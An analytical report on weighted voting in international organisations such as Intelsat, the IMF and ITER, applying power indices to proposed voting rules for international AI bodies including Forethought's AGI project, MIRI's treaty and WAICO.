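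The network did not exist yet, so the negotiators estimated its use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because it had heavy traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the 1964 text, including an annex that lists the resulting percentages, called quotas. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. The European quotas, including the Vatican's 0.05%, added up to 30.5%.

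Each member's quota determined both its votes and its share of the costs. The first phase was estimated to cost $200 million, of which the United States owed $122 million, the United Kingdom $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000. When competing bids for a contract were equally good, the members tried to spread the work among their countries in proportion to the quotas.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% instead of 61%, which is inconsistent with its other figures. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. Starting from 60.1%, the United States could have fallen to 49.9% and lost its majority, but Forethought also gives it a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Starting from 61%, the minimum is 50.6%, so 60.1% is probably 61.0% with two digits swapped.

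### Twelve and a half votes more than the largest member

With 61% of the votes, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, because the 1964 agreement required only a simple majority for them. The agreement listed fourteen kinds of decision that needed more support, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, user charges and the terms for new members. For these, the members in favour had to have at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, so the United States needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes.

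For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so after that delay the United States could go ahead with their support and without Europe's.

The table gives the normalised Banzhaf index if the European countries voted as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another.

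| Decision | Votes needed beyond the largest member's | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourteen listed kinds | 12.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some of the fourteen, after 60 days | 8.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

For the first two months, Europe could block any of the listed decisions, and the other three countries' votes made no difference. After that, the United States could get the votes it needed from either Europe or the other three. Europe's absolute index fell from 1/2 to 1/4, while the American one rose from 1/2 to 3/4. Delay therefore favored the United States in any dispute over satellites, contracts or launches.

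These figures assume that each bloc voted together. Europe bargained as one, but its members may not always have voted together. If they had voted separately, the United States could have reached 12.5 votes with the United Kingdom and France, or with Canada, Australia and France. France and West Germany together had only 12.2, so even they would have needed a third country. Without a European bloc, no single European country would have had a veto, and Canada, Australia and Japan would have had some influence from the start.

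The rule required 12.5% of the votes beyond those of the largest member, so the threshold moved with the American share. A proposal needed 73.5% of the votes when the United States had 61%, but would need only 63.1% if the American share fell to 50.6%. Under a fixed threshold of 73.5%, the United States would then have needed almost 23% from partners.

New members also weakened Europe's position, so its veto was secure only while few other countries had joined. Their arrival reduced everyone else's quota, and the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan fell below 8.5% as soon as anyone joined. But once the newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes in total, they and those three countries could provide the 12.5 votes without any European support. If the newcomers reached the full 17%, they could do so alone.

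In the four-member council, the same formula would set the threshold at 87.5%. At that level, the United States and China would share all the voting power. After 60 days the threshold would fall to 83.5%, and China would lose its veto.

### Managing without voting

COMSAT, the American member of the committee, also had influence because it managed the whole system. It drew up the annual programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated the bids for large contracts. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The committee could reject COMSAT's proposals, but the other members had to respond to plans that the largest member had written.

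Most decisions in the first period were unanimous, according to Forethought. The agreement told members to try for unanimity and to vote only if they failed. The weights could still have mattered, since everyone knew what would happen if the talks broke down. For example, Europe had more reason to settle within the first 60 days than afterward. But the voting record cannot show how much of any compromise came from the rules rather than from Europe's lack of satellites or the American wish for good publicity.

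The arrangement worked quickly. The members signed in August 1964, Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, and the network covered the whole world by 1969. In return for control, the United States agreed to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when all sides expected the American lead to be smaller.

### Votes by measured use

The promised negotiations began in 1969 and two years later produced a permanent agreement, which appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It could take effect only if two-thirds of the existing member states joined and those states held at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States could therefore have blocked the new agreement and kept the old rules in force. The agreement had to take effect within 18 months of opening for signature in August 1971, and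 it did so in February 1973, eight days before the deadline.

From then on, a member's investment share was its percentage of all use of the satellites. An accompanying operating agreement, which appears with the main text in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), laid down the method:

1. Add up the charges the member owed Intelsat for using the satellites in the previous six months.
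2. Divide by the number of days for which it owed charges, and ignore any member with fewer than 90 such days.
3. Convert the results into percentages, with a minimum of 0.05% for every member.
4. Repeat the calculation every year on 1 March, and also when a member joins or leaves.

Members' use of Intelsat was much easier to check than their compute would be. Intelsat ran the satellites and billed members for using them, so it already had the figures, and a member that exaggerated its use would have had to pay more. By contrast, no one runs all the world's AI chips or bills their owners.

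Whenever shares changed, members whose shares had risen also had to pay those whose shares had fallen, based on the value of Intelsat's assets. If the assets had been worth $500 million, for instance, moving from 5% to 6% would have cost a member $5 million. A member could ask to keep its old, smaller share if others agreed to take on the difference, which suggests that negotiators expected some members to prefer the money to the votes. A developer in a compute-weighted council would pay for its chips anyway, so it would pay nothing extra for the added votes.

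Only some kinds of use counted towards votes on the Board of Governors, the main governing body. These were international telephone, television and data services, along with some domestic services that crossed seas or other natural barriers. Ordinary domestic services increased a member's investment share but not its votes. The negotiators therefore had to decide which uses would count towards votes, as the drafters of a compute treaty would also have to do.

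The Board was meant to have about 20 Governors, plus up to five who represented regional groups of small users. Each Governor cast the votes of one member or of a group that had agreed to share a seat. No Governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other Governors. If the United States had 50% and there were 20 other Governors, each of those would gain half a percentage point, which would raise a 1% share to 1.5% but a 10% share only to 10.5%.

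The Board could approve a substantive proposal with the support of either at least four Governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but at most three Governors, regardless of how many votes they held. A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route, because the others held only 60%, but it could block the second only if three other Governors joined it. The United States therefore lost the veto it had held under the interim rules.

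The two-thirds requirement reduced the largest member's influence far more than the cap did. Suppose the Board had 21 Governors, one with 40% of the votes and twenty with 3% each. Under a simple majority rule, the largest Governor would have about 96% of the power by the normalised Banzhaf index. Under the Board's rules, it would have about 34%.

Two other Intelsat bodies gave every member one vote. Governments met in the Assembly of Parties, while Intelsat's owners, such as COMSAT and national post offices, met in the Meeting of Signatories. The agreement gave each signatory one vote, although Forethought's summary describes voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use. Both bodies needed a two-thirds majority for matters of substance. The Board ran the network, but the Meeting of Signatories had to approve any large increase in the members' total investment, so small users had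 some say over the cost.

### How Intelsat's shares changed

Intelsat's membership grew from 19 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983. By the mid-1990s, COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19%, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. That was still the largest share, but it was less than half of the 40% cap, so the cap no longer limited it. As other countries used the satellites more, the annual calculation shifted votes to them without a new treaty.

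The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat. In 1971 it launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small. Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union, although competition with it had been a main reason for creating Intelsat. It might be harder for an AI body to succeed without China, since China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

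Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables. Its rules required the same prices everywhere, so competition on busy routes also lowered prices in poor countries. Rich members lost interest in supporting the system. The Cold War had also ended, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. Its voting rules had adapted well as satellite use changed, but they could not stop large users from switching to other technologies.

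### The International Monetary Fund: shares that members must vote to change

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives each member a few basic votes plus more in proportion to its quota. The quota also sets how much the member pays in and affects how much it can borrow. A formula based mostly on a country's output and trade guides the quotas but does not change them automatically. A change needs 85% of the votes, and the United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can block one alone. A member's quota cannot change without its consent, but its share can still fall if other quotas rise. The United States can veto such increases to protect its share.

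In decisions by simple majority, the United States also has more power than its share of the votes, with an absolute Banzhaf index of about 75% and a normalised index of about 24%. Leech's studies of the fund likewise find that weighted voting gives the United States disproportionate power at the expense of other members. These indices are calculated as if each country voted separately. In practice, smaller countries join groups that elect a director to cast all their votes, and Forethought notes that the directors aim for consensus and seldom vote.

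The American share of the votes has fallen by about half from 33% in the 1940s, but the United States has kept its veto. An 80% threshold would no longer have protected the veto once that share dropped below 20%, but by then members had adopted an 85% threshold for the most important decisions.

The IMF's quotas have changed slowly. Governments agreed in 2010 to move votes towards China and other emerging economies, but the reform took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress took years to approve it. China's share rose from about 4% to 6%, although it produced about 15% of the world's output by then. In the next completed review, in December 2023, governments agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which left the shares unchanged. They asked the fund's directors to prepare options by June 2025 for redistributing the shares, as part of a further review. A council that required 85%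 of votes to update its compute shares could end up with shares as outdated as the IMF's.

### Votes for oil and for damaging the ozone layer

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, bases votes partly on oil consumption. At the start, each of its 16 members had 3 general votes, and another 100 votes were divided in proportion to consumption. The United States had 51 of the 148 votes, or 34%, Japan 18 and West Germany 11. A normal majority needed 60% of all the votes and at least half of the general votes cast, so the largest consumers could not decide alone. The United States could not block a proposal by itself, but it could with the support of any one of Japan, West Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom.

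The IEA's default rule mattered as much as the votes. If oil supplies fell by 7%, emergency measures would start automatically unless a special majority voted to stop them. A country that wanted to avoid sharing its oil therefore had to win a vote to stop the measures, rather than just block a vote to start them, as it could have under the usual arrangement. The agreement also provided for a yearly review of the voting weights, but members had to agree unanimously to any change. Only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can become full members of the IEA, so China has no vote despite being the world's second-largest consumer of oil.

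The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave weight to states' consumption of those chemicals in two ways. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined. If members later could not agree on tighter limits, a two-thirds majority of the states voting could adopt them for all members, provided the states in favor accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The largest consumers could therefore together block deeper or faster cuts.

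In 1990 the members agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and industrial countries. They also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but the money probably mattered at least as much to them as the voting rule, so their joining is weak evidence that weighted votes had kept them out.

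Voting by consumption also fits badly with a treaty meant to reduce consumption. A state that gave up the chemicals quickly would lose votes to states that did not, and if every state gave them up, there would be no consumption left to base votes on. A council that limited compute would have the same problem if it updated the voting shares, because members that cut back first would lose influence over what the others had to do. Fixing the shares at a date before the limits began would avoid this but preserve the old distribution of power.

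### Two scientific bodies

ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, weights votes by contribution. The EU's atomic energy community pays about 45.6% of the construction costs and has about the same share of the votes. The United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea have about 9% each. Under a simple majority rule, the European member could pass a proposal with any one partner, and the other six could pass one without it only if they all agreed. The European member would have 62 of the 74 swings, or about 84% of the voting power.

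ITER avoids this result by requiring unanimity for the budget, the appointment of its director, the division of costs, new members and changes to the treaty, so each of the seven members has a veto and one-seventh of the power over those decisions. The members accepted very unequal payments and votes, but they did not use weighted voting for the decisions that mattered most to them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, reserves seats on its 35-member Board of Governors for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Each Board member has one vote. The outgoing Board chooses these states each year, including the leading state in each region, and they usually take 13 seats. All IAEA member states elect the other 22. The 13 could not pass anything alone, but if they voted together they could block decisions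 that need a two-thirds majority, such as the budget.

The IAEA's founding treaty does not define "advanced", so the Board has had to judge which countries qualify, and politics has affected its choices. In 1977 it replaced South Africa with Egypt as the leading African state, although South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry. Many members objected to apartheid and suspected South Africa of building nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice had earlier stopped IMCO's members from using this kind of discretion against Liberia and Panama. The IAEA Board's seats are also hard to change. In 1999 the member states approved a larger Board of 43, but two-thirds of them had to ratify the change before it took effect, and more than 25 years later too few had.

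### Bitcoin's signals by computing power

Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator, has come closest to voting by compute. Miners use specialised computers to compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared record. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the computing power. Since about 2012, miners have been able to mark their blocks to signal that they are ready for a rule change. For several years, a change took effect once 95% of the blocks in a set period carried its signal. Later changes used periods of 2,016 blocks, about two weeks.

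Bitcoin's system needs no inspectors or declared totals, because anyone can count the blocks, and each count reflects the current distribution of computing power. The counts are accurate only on average. A miner with 10% of the computing power will add about 202 of every 2,016 blocks, but luck will often make the number about 13 higher or lower. The system also rewards computation that has no purpose outside Bitcoin.

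A 95% threshold let any group of Bitcoin miners with a little over 5% of the computing power veto a change. A change called SegWit stalled for months after signalling began in November 2016. The miners reached 95% only in the summer of 2017, after some users announced that their software would reject blocks without the signal and a group of companies negotiated a separate compromise. The users had no votes, but the bitcoins that miners earn would be worth little if users refused to accept their blocks. For the next major change, Taproot in 2021, developers lowered the threshold to 90%, and the miners reached it in about six weeks.

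Bitcoin miners also haven't always enforced the rules they signaled support for. In July 2015 they passed a 95% threshold for a stricter rule, but several large miners kept adding to an invalid block because they had not checked it, and the record split in two for several hours. Most miners also combine their computers in pools, and the pool's operator usually chooses the signal, so a few operators can control most of the votes.

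### Who joined, who gained and who could change the shares

Weighted voting is fairly uncommon. Forethought's survey, a rough note that draws partly on language models, cites a sample of 266 international organisations. After the Second World War, about 20% of them used weighted voting, 45% used equal votes with majority rule, and 35% required unanimity. Weighted voting is most common in development banks, where members contribute money, and in organisations that regulate trade in a single commodity, where there are clear figures for imports and exports.

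Large states have sometimes made weighted votes a condition of joining. The United States led Intelsat with a majority of the votes but has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which did not adopt weighted voting. Forethought links the US absence to the lack of weighted voting, although the United States also had other objections to the seabed rules. Small states often join even when they get few votes. The Netherlands, for example, joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 1% of the votes.

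These small states may join because of what they receive in return. Members of Intelsat got satellite links, a return on their investment and free access to its inventions, and members of the banks get loans or influence over lending. An AI body that shared models or chips could offer similar benefits, and some proposals for a joint AI project follow Intelsat for this reason. A council that only restricted training would have much less to offer a country with 1% of the votes.

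Under simple majority, the largest member often has more power than its share of the votes. This is true in the IMF and would be true in ITER. All the international bodies described here limited this advantage for at least some decisions by requiring a higher share of the votes, a minimum number of members or unanimity. Members that could supply the missing votes then gained power. Europe gained the most from Intelsat's early rules, as long as it stayed united and few new members joined.

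How voting shares change depends mostly on who has to approve the change. Intelsat recalculated its members' votes every year, and the weight of miners' signals in Bitcoin follows their computing power from block to block. In the IMF and the IEA, members that stand to lose votes can block or delay the change. The American share of votes took about 80 years to halve in the IMF, but fell by more than two-thirds in about 30 years in Intelsat.

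Automatic updating can also concentrate power. Under Intelsat's rule, the United States lost votes because other countries' use of satellites grew faster. But the American share of new AI compute has recently risen, and if that continued, the same rule would give the United States a larger share of the votes every year.

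## What voting rules have been proposed for international AI bodies?

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, sets out a plan for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Countries would get votes in proportion to their equity, or ownership share, in the project. This closely resembles weighting votes by compute, because the investors' money would pay for very large training runs.

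The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the plan and also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He based it on Intelsat, calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

### A majority for the United States

The project's nine founding members would be the United States, four countries that already share intelligence with it (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four that are essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip industry, to make China more likely to join.

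| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it agrees not to train frontier models itself. These countries receive the 10%, half of it in equal shares and half in proportion to population. Companies can buy some of the last 23% and collect profits on it, but they cannot vote.

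Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make all of them alone. The draft treaty attached to the plan lists nine kinds of major decision, including which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to punish a violation and how to amend the treaty. All other decisions are ordinary. Members would need the project's approval for their own training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Approving those runs and changing the limit are not listed as major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide by itself which training runs outside the project went ahead, including those of American companies.

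Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any major decision because the other members have at most 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need the agreement of at least five other founders.

Any four of the other founders could therefore block a major decision too, however little equity they held. The four chip-supplying countries could do this together, as could the United States' four intelligence partners (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The United States could not pass a major decision with only its intelligence partners, because together they would be only five founders.

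### Shares without votes

The American share of the votes depends on who buys the last 23% of the equity. If companies bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and would meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only check on the United States.

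The same thing would happen at the start, before any company had bought a share, because the plan sells the 23% in stages and unsold equity carries no votes. The United States would begin with 67.5% of the votes, and its share would fall below two-thirds only after later members had bought more than one percentage point of voting equity. Each point that went to a company instead of a country would help the United States. The plan's list of major decisions includes refusing a willing member but not choosing between willing buyers.

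The draft treaty makes the founders' role uncertain. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes the founder test, but the treaty's voting clause requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that clause, the United States could initially make every major decision alone, and could even amend the treaty to remove any other protection its partners had negotiated. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill says elsewhere that he wants meaningful constraints on American power in the most important decisions.

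Several other parts of the text have more than one possible reading:

- The reserved 10% may carry no votes. Votes follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members get and non-members in good standing do not. Without those votes, the United States would start with 52 of 67, or 77.6%, and would keep two-thirds until later members had bought more than 11 points of voting equity.
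- The plan gives votes only to countries, while the treaty denies them only to companies and individuals. The EU, which the treaty invites to join, is neither. If it bought shares without votes, its money would increase the American share of the votes just as a company's would.
- "Two-thirds" could mean two-thirds of all the equity, including shares that carry no votes. If companies held 23% and the reserved 10% did not vote, the nine founders would have 67% of the equity between them, barely over the line. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block a major decision.

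Voting rules are usually read as ignoring non-voting shares, and on that reading the sale to companies gives the United States two-thirds of the votes. If the rule counts non-voting shares, the sale gives almost every founder a veto. A real treaty would have to define which shares count.

The plan also does not specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the project's board. If the eight divided their share by economic output, New Zealand would have roughly 0.2% and the Netherlands slightly under 1%, so two of the nine founders might have no seat. One of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

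### What the founder test does to everyone's power

The table gives each member's normalised Banzhaf index for major decisions if either companies or China bought the whole 23%. It assumes that the eight smaller founders have equal shares, that the reserved 10% carries no votes, and that non-voting shares do not count towards the threshold.

| Buyer of the 23% | Founder test | United States | Each other founder | China |
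|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | 24.9% | 9.4% | Not a voter |
| Companies | No | 100% | 0% | Not a voter |
| China | Yes | 24.9% | 9.4% | 0% |
| China | No | 44.1% | 4.4% | 20.6% |

With the founder test, the eight smaller founders together hold three-quarters of the power over major decisions but only 15% of the equity. The United States keeps its veto, so its absolute index is 93/256, or about 36%, compared with about 14% for each smaller founder.

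China would have 23 of the 90 votes, more than all the smaller founders combined, but those votes would never affect a major decision. Every major decision needs the United States and five other founders, and any such group would already have about 61 votes, over the two-thirds required. China's money would therefore buy only profits and the other benefits of membership. This depends on the smaller founders having equal shares. If the smallest had much less equity than the rest, some groups of six would fall short of two-thirds and China could supply the missing votes.

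The index also treats the founders as independent, although all eight are close partners of the United States. If five of them always followed the United States, the founder test would not restrain it. MacAskill recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, which would give them more bargaining power and make them a stronger check later. Four of them voting together could block any major decision.

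### Why MacAskill accepts an American majority

His main reason is feasibility. The United States dominates AI, and he expects it would still do so under the most likely alternatives, whether private companies or the US government builds AGI. A project that left the United States in charge of most decisions would require less of it and could also act faster. Forethought says the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions, which it expects to bring most of the benefits of an international project.

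The other countries would offer money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips and chip-making equipment, or to sell them to China. MacAskill accepts that such threats sound unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed that AGI was close and that a country without it might lose all its power.

This argument explains why the United States might join and why its allies might prefer a small say to none, but not why the American share should be 52%. Any share above half would give the United States the same control over ordinary decisions, and the proposal includes no calculation that derives 52% from the American position in AI.

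MacAskill proposes other safeguards in addition to voting. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. The United States would have a veto over every other major step, but not over this one. These safeguards are meant to work even if the United States breaks the treaty and seizes the data centres on its territory. However, the draft treaty does not mention the switches or the divided model.

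The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. The members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then the project might have built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so the interim voting rules could govern the most important decisions.

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that global investment in AI development, within a framework set by governments, would be more practical and inclusive than a project modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. If the investors received ordinary voting shares, companies and individuals would have votes, which they would not have under MacAskill's plan. Their influence would depend on how many shares they could afford and on whether one shareholder held far more than the rest.

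### Two equal vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, proposes a treaty to stop AI development. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would give control to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, and both would have to consent to any decision. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could invite some of them to take part in its debates, but they would have no vote.

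Under this rule, the United States and China each have half of the Banzhaf power and everyone else has none, even though the United States has about five times as much compute as China in the four-member council. A threshold between 85% and 90% gives the same result in that council. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that a small Council can change the rules faster. They do not derive the rule from compute shares.

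The Council could admit more members, but under a consensus rule each newcomer would also get a veto. With a third member, the share of possible coalitions that could pass a proposal would fall from 1/4 to 1/8, and the absolute indices of the United States and China would each fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Both therefore have a reason to keep the Council small, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, they might remain its only members.

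The effect of the vetoes depends on the kind of training run:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, are illegal unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, which either country can veto.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Either can refuse. A German laboratory could therefore need the consent of two foreign governments for a run in Germany, while Germany had no vote on the rules.
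- Runs below 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100 chips about a week, need no approval.

A disagreement between the two countries would therefore usually leave the restrictions in force. This suits a treaty meant to stop development, but it also makes the restrictions hard to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year. The treaty would try to slow this decline by restricting research on better training methods. If such research continued in secret, developers could train increasingly capable models within a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and either country could refuse to lower the limit.

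The treaty partly addresses this problem by letting the head of the technical body change the limits immediately, without negotiation, if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Both governments must also agree on who holds the post.

Enforcement is a weak point of the consensus rule. The Council approves short-notice inspections and can judge whether a country has broken the treaty, so the United States or China might be able to block an inquiry into its own conduct. Scher and colleagues would therefore keep some powers outside the Council. Both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence, and any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could respond with sanctions or, in an emergency, with force. The Council would review cyber and military action. In a serious dispute, a country's power to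 act alone could matter more than its vote, and most members have far less of that power than the United States or China.

### A seat for every state

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including eight that joined soon afterwards. Members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan or any EU country.

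Any state can join WAICO. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the organization's design with 14 other AI agreements, strategies and institutions just before the signing. They found that no established international body combined open membership, no test of a country's political values, and a focus on development. Western-led bodies tend to admit countries that share their values and to focus on rights and safety.

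WAICO's voting rule is much less clear than its membership rule. In June, Guey and colleagues noted that its founders had not yet specified who would pay or who would decide. According to SESEC, the July agreement created a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, but neither SESEC nor the ministry explains how the Council votes. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first founding member to approve it, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational.

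China's power would depend heavily on the voting rule. With one vote for each of the 37 members and a simple majority, China and Dominica would each have 2.7% of the voting power, and each would decide the outcome about 13% of the time if the others voted by coin toss. If the Council required consensus, every member would have a veto. If it weighted votes by compute, China would probably have more than half of the votes, because the countries with most of the remaining compute are not members. Compute weighting would be hard to defend for an organisation that presents itself as open to all.

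Under any of these rules, China could still have more influence than its vote gives it. It proposed WAICO and hosts its headquarters, and most of the other members have limited AI capabilities. SESEC asks whether those members will adopt China-led standards. COMSAT had a similar advantage in Intelsat because it wrote the plans that the other members voted on.

At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a seat can bring much less than equal power. Under MIRI's treaty, countries outside the Council could speak at its meetings if invited but could not vote.

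Even if MacAskill's reserved equity carried votes, it would also give most countries very little say, so it would spread profits more than control. If about 190 countries were in good standing, a country with 10 million people would have about 0.03%. India, with almost a fifth of the world's population, would have about 0.9%, still too little for a place on the board.

MacAskill considers a UN-led project more legitimate than the one he proposes and more likely to include China. He rejects it mainly because he thinks it is less feasible, and because it would involve more concessions to authoritarian countries and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

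None of these three bodies would give AI developers a vote. MacAskill's project would hire one or more of them to build its models, and MIRI's treaty would restrict what they could train. The table shows who could pass or block a decision under each rule.

| Body and type of decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project, ordinary decisions | The United States alone | The United States alone |
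| Forethought's project, major decisions, while the United States has two-thirds of the votes | The United States and any five other founders | The United States, or any four other founders |
| Forethought's project, major decisions, once the United States has less than two-thirds | The United States, at least five other founders, and enough votes to reach two-thirds | The United States, any four other founders, or any group with more than a third of the votes |
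| Forethought's project, major decisions under the treaty's voting clause, while the United States has two-thirds | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| MIRI's treaty, Council decisions | The United States and China together | Either country |
| MIRI's treaty, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | An American and a Chinese inspector together | Either inspector |
| MIRI's treaty, 30-day emergency changes to the limits | The head of the technical body | Either country, by refusing to extend the change |
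| WAICO, Council decisions | Unclear | Unclear |

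## What would a fair distribution of voting power be?

Neither MacAskill's plan nor MIRI's starts from a standard of fairness. A power index can show that a rule gives China 10% of the power, for example, but judging whether that share is fair requires a separate standard.

Fairness could be judged by at least five standards, which give widely different results. The United States should have 75% of the voting power in a world AI body by one standard and about 0.5% by another.

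### Power in proportion to contribution

Members that supply more of an organisation's resources lose more if it decides badly, and those who stand to lose more from a decision should have more influence over it. A member that provides 15% of the resources should therefore have 15% of the power. This argument fits Intelsat and ITER, whose members paid for satellites and a reactor.

The argument from contribution suits compute less well. In the four-member council, the United States would get 75% of the votes without giving the council any chips, and its companies would keep the profits from theirs. If contribution is what matters, votes should depend on what members give the council, such as money for inspections or chips for a shared project.

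A defender of compute weights could answer that accepting limits is also a contribution. A country that opens 75% of the world's AI chips to inspection gives up more than one that opens 5%. But this argument would justify votes only for compute that the rules cover, so a member that exempted its military data centres could not claim votes for them.

A voting rule can also combine contribution with other tests. *reconciling power and equality* (2000) recommends a double majority, in which a proposal needs a majority of members and a majority of weighted votes, with weights that would usually reflect what each member pays. The paper calls this "voting by count and account" and takes it from the written rulings of a seventeenth-century community leader in Moravia. Under this rule, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could not pass a proposal by themselves in the five-developer council. Each would have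 24.1% of the power instead of 28.6%, and each smaller developer would have 17.2% instead of 14.3%.

### Equal power for states

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and international law treats those states as equals. Each gives up the same right to decide for itself, so each should have the same power. If each of the 193 UN members had one vote, each would have about 0.5% of the power.

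States have very different populations. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, point out that equal votes for districts of unequal population can let the small ones impose decisions that most citizens oppose. In 2005, the less populous half of the world's countries had less than 4% of its people.

Small states can reply that they have little besides a vote to protect them. The Netherlands can threaten to withhold chip-making machines, but most countries have nothing comparable, so a vote may be their only influence over AI. If decisions also had to pass a population test, as in the EU Council, small states could not outvote most of the world's people.

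Equal votes in the four-member council would not meet this standard. Each member would have 25% of the power, but well over a hundred states would share the single vote held by the rest of the world.

### Equal power for people

Perhaps every person should have the same influence, whatever country they live in. People would not vote in the council themselves. They would choose a government, which would cast all of the country's votes the same way. Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 what this implies:

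1. A citizen decides the country's position only if all the others split evenly. If there are *N* voters (an odd number) and each tosses a coin, the chance of this is the number of ways to divide the other *N* − 1 into equal halves, divided by 2ᴺ⁻¹. It is 1/2 with three voters and 3/8 with five.
2. In a large country, this chance is close to √(2 ÷ π*N*). It is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. A hundred times as many voters therefore leaves each with a tenth of the chance.
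3. A citizen's influence on the council is this chance multiplied by the country's absolute Banzhaf index, which is the chance that the country decides the council's vote.
4. Citizens of all countries have equal influence if each country's index is proportional to √*N*, because the two effects then cancel out.
5. If votes are a good guide to power in the council, each country's votes should also be proportional to √*N*.

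This is Penrose's square-root law. Based on 2005 populations, it would give China 5.0% of the votes in a world assembly and the United States 2.4%, although China had more than four times as many people.

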